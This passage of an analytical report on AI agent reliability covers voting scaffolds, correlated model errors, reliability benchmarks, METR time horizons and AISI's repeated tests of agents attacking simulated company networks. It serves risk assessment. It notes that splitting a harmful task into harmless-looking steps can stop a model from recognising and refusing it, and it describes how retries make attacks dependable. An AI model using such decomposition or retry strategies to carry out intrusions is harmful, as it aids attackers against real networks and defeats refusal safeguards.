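Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, kept the strategy in the prompt and changed only the puzzle, to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. The solutions are thousands of times shorter than MAKER's, but the steps are less uniform. The table gives success rates over 50 runs with the same one-move-at-a-time method, first without voting and then with a required lead of three votes. The last column adds lookahead, explained below.

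| Model and pieces per side | Moves | No voting | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

Most steps had error rates near zero, but on a few hard steps the model was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer, so extra votes could not help. Puzzle size predicted these failures poorly. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 15-piece puzzles but 96% of the 16-piece ones.

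The scaffold uses lookahead when the votes on a step disagree. The model then writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. The scaffold discards sequences that contradict moves already made and takes its votes from the rest. Planning ahead exposes some mistakes that look fine in isolation. Lookahead made o4-mini slightly worse on easy steps and much better on hard ones. It can also lower the overall success rate, as the last row of the table shows.

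Open-ended work is probably more like Checkers Jumping than the Towers of Hanoi, with long routine stretches and a few decisions that a model tends to get wrong the same way each time. It also lacks the written strategy that the model was given for both puzzles. MAKER is strong evidence that a scaffold can make a small model execute a known procedure almost perfectly, which matters for any harmful task that already has a written procedure. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where the agent has to find the procedure.

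Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting work this finely would make AI safer, because each call has a narrow purpose that people can audit. But it could also make misuse harder to prevent, because a model that receives one harmless-looking step has no way to recognise the whole task and refuse it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model can correct the first only where it doesn't make the same mistakes, and several studies have found that models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between them. More accurate models shared more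 of their errors, so they may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Model judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and estimated that the panel carried as much information as about two independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

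These figures come from questions with a short list of possible answers, which forces wrong answers to coincide. Open-ended questions leave room for wrong answers to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this by taking 12 answers to each problem from one model, Qwen3-235B, and comparing three ways to choose among them. The first chose the most common answer. The second had a single model score all the answers. The third used a panel of Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers. These models solved the problem independently, and their most common answer decided the choice. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method chose correctly.

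| Problem set | Most common of the 12 | One model scores them | Panel of four models | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

In competition mathematics, the panel picked a right answer whenever one was available, though the set has only 30 problems. The other two methods did far worse. In science, where the models share more misconceptions, the panel recovered few of the available right answers. Its members all agreed on the same wrong answer in 3% of the science questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but in none of the competition problems. Voting cannot distinguish these errors from unanimous right answers.

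Part of the panel's advantage came from adding other capable models, since its majority answer was right on 70% of the AIME 2024 problems, more than a perfect choice among Qwen's 12 answers could achieve. Liu therefore also compared panels of matched size and accuracy, and the panel with more varied errors still did better. In this experiment, four different models beat 32 answers from one. An attacker who adds a second model to a scaffold may gain from both its capability and its different errors, and the result no longer shows what the first model could do with better software alone.

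The largest comparison of verifiers supports the preference for mixed teams. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. They measured how much more often answers accepted by a verifier were correct than unchecked answers. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

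Part of the reason seems to be that models have particular trouble detecting their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written them. Even after the paper adjusted for lenient verifiers and for errors that fool every model, the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

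A different checker also has to be good enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three models examined closely, marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify errors in the stronger models' work. All three models spotted errors more easily in Claude's own solutions. Someone with access to one strong model and several weak ones may therefore gain little from cross-checking.

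Adding judges has equally mixed results. Iyengar compared a single opinion from a pool of eight model judges with a majority vote of nine opinions. On mathematics problems, the vote changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges. On graduate science questions, it added 1.2 points when the judges had four answers to choose from and 4.8 when they had 64. Splitting the attempts at mathematics problems between two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, added only 1.6 points. It would have added 5 if the models had failed independently, but they mostly failed on the same problems.

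### Comparing whole scaffolds

Agents in practical use combine tools, planning and checks, so one part can cancel out a gain in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three complete scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest, ReAct, the model repeatedly thinks, acts and looks at the result. The second has a planner, an actor that carries out the plan and a rater that reviews progress. The third writes a plan, then executes it. Each of five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each scaffold.

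The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% of them correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault at the provider, and counting those as failures halves the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable of the three Claude models depended on it most.

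Richer scaffolds often did not help. On the easier questions, Opus's scores differed by no more than three points across the three scaffolds, excluding faulty attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on these questions with the plan-first scaffold, about 23 points below its best result. GPT-5.5's scores varied by 4 points across scaffolds on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The scaffold with a rater had no clear advantage over ReAct for either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planning ahead also did not show the expected benefit on tasks that involved reading documents, although there were only 16 of these.

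A richer scaffold did not necessarily cost more. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with a rater and 6.4 for the plan-first one. It also recovered from tool errors in only 38% of the attempts that had them, compared with 57% for the rater scaffold and 51% for the plan-first one. The cost per correct answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with the plan-first scaffold, the most accurate combination at 86%, to $1.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the rater.

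The comparison with ReAct is flawed because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. All the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. A model that already plans and checks at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it do so.

Splitting up a task can also lose part of it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness and similar properties. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold changed the overall scores by less than two points. A third scaffold, which divided each question among several model calls, lowered them by 7.3 points because it usually left out the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model was then answering a different question from the one in the test. A scaffold like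 this can make an agent fail at something its model does well.

### A search with an exact checker

Few verifiers reject every wrong answer, but proof checkers in mathematics do. A proof checker is a program that confirms each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to make sure the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Once they have, one accepted proof is enough, however many other attempts fail.

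OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows what a search can achieve under these conditions. On September 8, 2026, the company published a solution to this Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's report "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time.

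Nobody has published a comparison run with fewer agents, a weaker model or no proof checker, so it is unclear how much the number of agents, the model and the checker each contributed. It is also disputed how much of the strategy the agents found themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy.

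### When a better scaffold is enough

Retries can raise a tiny success rate but not a rate of zero. In Brown and colleagues' tests on competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Models from the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

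Failure in one scaffold is still weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. o4-mini never solved the 13-piece puzzle with single moves and voting, but it reached 76% with lookahead. A tester who had tried only the first scaffold might have concluded that the puzzle needed a better model. Some tasks seem to be unsolvable with any scaffold available at a given time. Iyengar counted 26 bugs in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had fixed, though these systems differed in both model and scaffold.

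The boundary between the two also moves, because developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate round of self-checking barely improved the newer models' answers, perhaps because the models had already checked them. Anyone who uses such a model then gets a gain that once required reliability engineering.

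When a model finds right answers only some of the time, the size of the gain depends on how its answers are checked. An exact checker turns every right answer into a success. Ordinary tests accept most right answers but also some wrong ones. Checking by a different model helps more in some subjects than in others, and a model's review of its own work helps least. This order depends on the task. When Iyengar tried a score that combines many weak verifiers, it chose correctly on 86–93% of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for model judges. On graduate science questions it chose correctly 43% of the time, less often than a single judge.

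An agent's record in one field therefore doesn't reliably predict how much retries would help it in another, unless the checks are equally good. Retries tend to help more with harmful tasks whose results the agent can test by running something, so bug-finding systems that run their own checks deserve particular attention.

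## Benchmarks that run the same task many times

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers compare agents. Most benchmarks run each agent once per task and report the share of tasks it completed, so an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores the same as one that solves each task half of the time.

To tell the two apart, testers have to run each task several times and publish how much the results vary. They should also change details that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rewording instructions, renaming data fields and making tools fail at random, because agents encounter all of these in real use. They also recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, since an agent can stop working when the software around it changes.

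### Early scores on τ-bench

τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, has agents serve simulated customers who want refunds or changed bookings. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recall one of its early results. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing a task in all of eight runs was only 25%.

That gap is large, but it would have been much larger if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o. Its pass^8 would then have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The actual pass^8 of 25% means that GPT-4o could do a good share of the tasks nearly every time, and that many of its failures were on the other tasks.

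Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. Researchers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, which make even a perfect agent fail on every run. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 sound tasks to test models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy was much higher than on the full set, but consistency did not improve in the same way. Even the newest models succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

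### Twelve measures of reliability

Those runs were part of a larger Princeton University study that tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. The study used twelve measures. Four measure consistency, meaning whether five runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same. Three measure robustness, or how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the request. Three measure predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Two measure safety, or how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

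The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a great deal but the overall score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Newer models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording a request could still cause errors.

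The formula for outcome consistency affects what that last result means. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)^2

On each task, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. The scores are then averaged over all tasks. Businesses have good reason to score agents this way, because they can give the tasks an agent always fails to a person. On a harmful task, however, the score can fall as the agent becomes more dangerous. If an agent goes from never succeeding to succeeding half of the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, even though an attacker who can retry can now benefit from it.

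Suppose an older model always solves two of ten tasks and never solves the other eight, while a newer one always solves six and solves the other four half of the time. Accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, and the number of tasks solved reliably triples, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6. The newer model is more dangerous despite its lower consistency.

The score is also imprecise when it is based on only five runs. The agent in the opening example that succeeds once in thirty tries would fail all five runs 84% of the time and score a perfect 1. An agent that succeeds at random half of the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven.

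The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. But a small model that fails many tasks on every run also gets a perfect consistency score on each of them.

Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give very different results. The study therefore shows how reliability changes from one model release to the next, but not how much an engineer could improve the reliability of a given model.

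### How long a task an agent can do dependably

METR's time horizons are closer to what an attacker would want to know. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs each agent six times on every task. (The UK AI Security Institute estimates similar horizons for hacking alone.) A logistic curve, fitted separately to each agent, relates success to the length of the task:

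success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting success to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models from the past two years.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 min | 57 s |
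| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

The 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, below the ratio of 0.32 that the half-life model predicts. The ratio varies without a clear trend, which fits METR's conclusion that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates.

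When time horizons grow steadily, dependable success at a task follows occasional success after a delay. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate, it will reach today's 50% horizon in about eleven months. Consistent with this, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was longer than the 50% horizon of o3, released a year earlier. If the same pattern holds for harmful tasks, a developer whose model completes such a task half the time can expect new models to complete it dependably within about a year, even if nobody improves the scaffold.

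### What a 50% success rate is made of

GPT-5 was the agent mentioned earlier that always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third. Those tasks take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised the estimate using a larger set of tasks.

If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of solving every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Its results therefore depended much more on the task than on luck. Even with a perfect verifier, six attempts at each task would raise the share solved only from about half to about two thirds.

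GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about one in three of the two-hour tasks. This also matters for risk, because a tester who reads "50% at two hours" might conclude that the model is too erratic for any task of that length.

### Why the figures stop at 80% and 16 hours

A 99% horizon would depend on how often agents fail very easy tasks, which they occasionally do. By the formula above, the published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. In a March 2026 analysis, METR refitted the curve as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing those few failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours. The implied 99% horizon would rise twelvefold, to about four minutes. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower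 rates, but that is an extrapolation.

The same analysis suggests that the published 80% horizons are too low. Other reasonable curves raise them by up to 100% for recent models, while lowering the 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths also tend to make the published 80% horizons too low. Recent models may therefore dependably complete longer tasks than the table shows.

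METR has few long tasks to test with. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported when Mythos Preview reached that range. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Estimates are very uncertain even below 16 hours. The estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 has a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

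The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one kind of systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

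Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. A slightly better model can therefore move quickly from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement. The 80% horizons in the table crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2024 and 2025, so their growth in that period may overstate how much more dependable agents became.

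### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues focused on task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them into four groups by length, from under 5 minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest, though the three best models still succeeded about 80% of the time on the longest.

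The kind of work mattered more than the time it would take a person. Scores, which included credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions from an agent, so the agent has few chances to make a mistake.

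Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if errors at each step were independent. That is true of some of the weaker models they tested. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks, so with independent errors it would have completed about 33% of tasks with four times as many steps, but it completed 22%. The conclusion does not hold for the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the shortest tasks and 85% of those four times as long, but with independent errors it would have completed only 74% of the longer tasks.

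They also found that strong models' results vary more from task to task on long tasks than on short ones, while weak models' results vary less. They take this pattern as a sign of capability, but most of it follows from the average success rates. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. A strong model that drops from 94% to 83% moves towards that point, while a weak one that drops from 18% to 5% moves away from it. Based on the average success rates alone, the variance on long tasks should be 2.4 times that on short tasks for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.3 times for Llama 3.1 8B. The measured ratios were 2.6 and 0.26.

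The second scaffold, a modest attempt at reliability engineering, gave the agent a notepad and showed the model its notes at every step. On long tasks, it helped none of the ten models and made some worse.

Although the study defines reliability by pass^k, its main results are success rates for single runs. These rates fall as tasks get longer, but they don't distinguish tasks that an agent always fails from those it fails only sometimes.

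### Whether reliability is lagging

The Princeton study and METR seem to disagree about whether agents are becoming dependable.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | How steady, robust and predictable an agent is on a fixed set of tasks | The length of task an agent completes at a given success rate |
| Tasks | Customer service and general assistance | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
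| An agent that always fails | Perfect outcome consistency | No meaningful horizon |
| Result | Reliability rose much less than accuracy | 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates |

Much of the disagreement can come from the definitions. For example, a hypothetical agent attempts four tasks that last 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. It follows METR's curve with β = 0.6, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6, and its 50% horizon grows from 15 minutes to 16 hours.

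| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Average success on the four tasks | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 1.5 min | 26% | 0.33 |
| 1 h | 6 min | 41% | 0.19 |
| 4 h | 24 min | 59% | 0.19 |
| 16 h | 1 h 35 min | 74% | 0.33 |

Both horizons grow 64-fold and average success nearly triples, but outcome consistency ends at the same level it started. As the agent improves, it begins to succeed consistently on short tasks and stops failing consistently on long ones, and these changes cancel out. The same agent could therefore produce both METR's finding and Princeton's.

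The formula can't explain everything, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall Princeton score. Another two ninths measure robustness to failing tools and changed formats, which had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum. The rest includes things METR does not measure, such as whether an agent takes its steps in the same order each time or can judge its own chances of success. Some of these matter little for misuse, since an attacker has no reason to care about the order of the steps and can get around a model's sensitivity to wording by rephrasing the request until it works.

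The studies also agree that the 80% horizon has not gained on the 50% horizon, so at any given time agents can do many tasks sometimes but not reliably. Reliability lags in that sense, but it is also growing, because the tasks that agents do reliably keep getting longer. For a harmful task of fixed length, that growth matters more than the lag.

### How close agents are to near-perfect success

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably remain so for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep designing harder tasks. They are responding to some people's objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a capable enough model will succeed every time.

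The results from late 2026 mostly support them on open-ended work. METR published its latest tests on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

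AI also seems to be less reliable at ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while real research is messier. Some harmful tasks resemble METR's and others resemble real research, so the longer horizons are a better guide for breaking into a computer than for running a laboratory project.

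None of these results shows an agent close to 99.9% on whole, open-ended tasks, and no benchmark described here could confirm such a figure. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Running each of τ-bench's 26 sound tasks five times gives 130 runs. If an agent passed them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

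Agents can be more reliable on narrow steps than on whole tasks, as Meyerson and colleagues showed by completing a million-move puzzle. If someone can divide a harmful task into steps that simple, an agent can exceed a 99.9% success rate on each step long before any model reaches that rate on whole tasks unaided.

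## Repeated hacking tests on simulated networks

Hacking has the best record of repeated tests among harmful tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack hurts nobody. A run either reaches the final objective or it doesn't, so successes are easy to count. But one run can take many hours and tens of millions of tokens. Testers therefore often have only about ten runs per model, and counts that small are weaker evidence than they seem.

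### Ten attempts at "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is a range that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. It gave each agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first full completions, by Claude Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint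 (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Full completions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The confidence interval shows how much luck could have affected each count. It is a range of success rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of such experiments, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

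The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, but chance could easily produce that difference. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, those successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, which gives 167,960 equally likely arrangements. The first checkpoint gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. A gap at least as large in the other direction is just as likely, so Fisher's exact test gives a total probability of 37% (p = 0.37). Statisticians usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

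The same test gives p = 0.21 when comparing Opus 4.6 with the first checkpoint and p = 0.01 when comparing it with the later one. Completions alone therefore support little beyond the claim that the later checkpoint was better than Opus 4.6.

Ten runs are too few to tell whether the later checkpoint was better than the first. Testers would need nearly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. Other evidence points to an improvement. AISI reports that the later checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

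Step counts give some information that completion rates don't. The first checkpoint's three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would get each step right 96.3% of the time and average 18 steps across all runs, including successful ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures came later than they would if every step were equally hard. This fits TechInformed's description of later steps as needing longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A scaffold that helped with only a few hard steps might therefore raise the completion rate a lot. Some failed runs may also have stopped only because they ran out of tokens.

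By July 2026, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, TechInformed reports. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17, about as many as Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, put Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier. But its developer planned to release the weights for download, which would let anyone who has them build any scaffold around the model.

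### From no successes to nothing but successes

"The Last Ones" is a weakly defended network with a route that its designers planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and they received no hints.

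| Model | Solved | 95% confidence interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval to 62%. Even a perfect record over 12 runs is compatible with failing one time in four, so these results show that the models usually succeed but not that they almost never fail. They also can't show which model is more reliable. The two models differ in speed and price. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber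 test in five hours* (2026).

Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the people who built the test had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking.

In the published results for this range, no model succeeded only some of the time. That may be because AISI has published results for only three models, all from OpenAI. A model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in ability might well have solved the range occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a small chance of success that its runs didn't reveal. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, as the table for "The Last Ones" shows.

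Retries within a run can also make the middle stage very short. Suppose an attack has ten obstacles, and the agent has enough tokens for 20 tries at each. Suppose also that failed tries have no consequences, and that the agent can tell when it has got past an obstacle. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the agent completes the attack with probability (1 − (1 − q)^20)^10.

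| Success per try | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 99% |

A tester who ran the agent a dozen times would probably see no successful runs at 5% per try, and no failed runs at 30%. A model that is still wrong on 70% of its tries can therefore look completely dependable, and one new generation of models could take an agent from never succeeding in these tests to always succeeding. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published how often the Astra models failed at each obstacle. But they show that such a jump doesn't require the model to have become nearly perfect at anything.

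Detection would undo much of this, as with the earlier 32-step chain. If each failed try had a 10% chance of exposing and ending the attack, the agent with q = 30% would complete the attack only 12% of the time, compared with 79% if that chance were 1%.

The machines on Zero Energy's simulated network had automated protection, but nobody monitored them, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists both gaps among AISI's own caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. It had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual today. Software updates stopped before September 2026.

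The main caveat is that a mistake in the network's configuration let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete first. The 11 and 12 successes are therefore for an easier task than the one AISI designed, and it is unknown how often the models would have solved the intended version. The comparison between models may still be fair if the same mistake was there for GPT-5.6 Sol, since that model failed anyway.

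Results on the two ranges suggest that occasional successes may not always give early warning of dependable ones. On "The Last Ones", models went through a stage of partial success that lasted at least from one checkpoint of Mythos Preview to the next. On Zero Energy, the first model to succeed did so nearly every time, so a tester who waited for a first success before preparing would have had no early warning.

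### More tokens for the same model

The range tests compare different models. AISI's work on token budgets provides the clearest evidence that an agent can become more reliable without a new model.

AISI estimates 80% time horizons from a separate set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, as METR does from its own tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap low so that it can compare new models with old ones.

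In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

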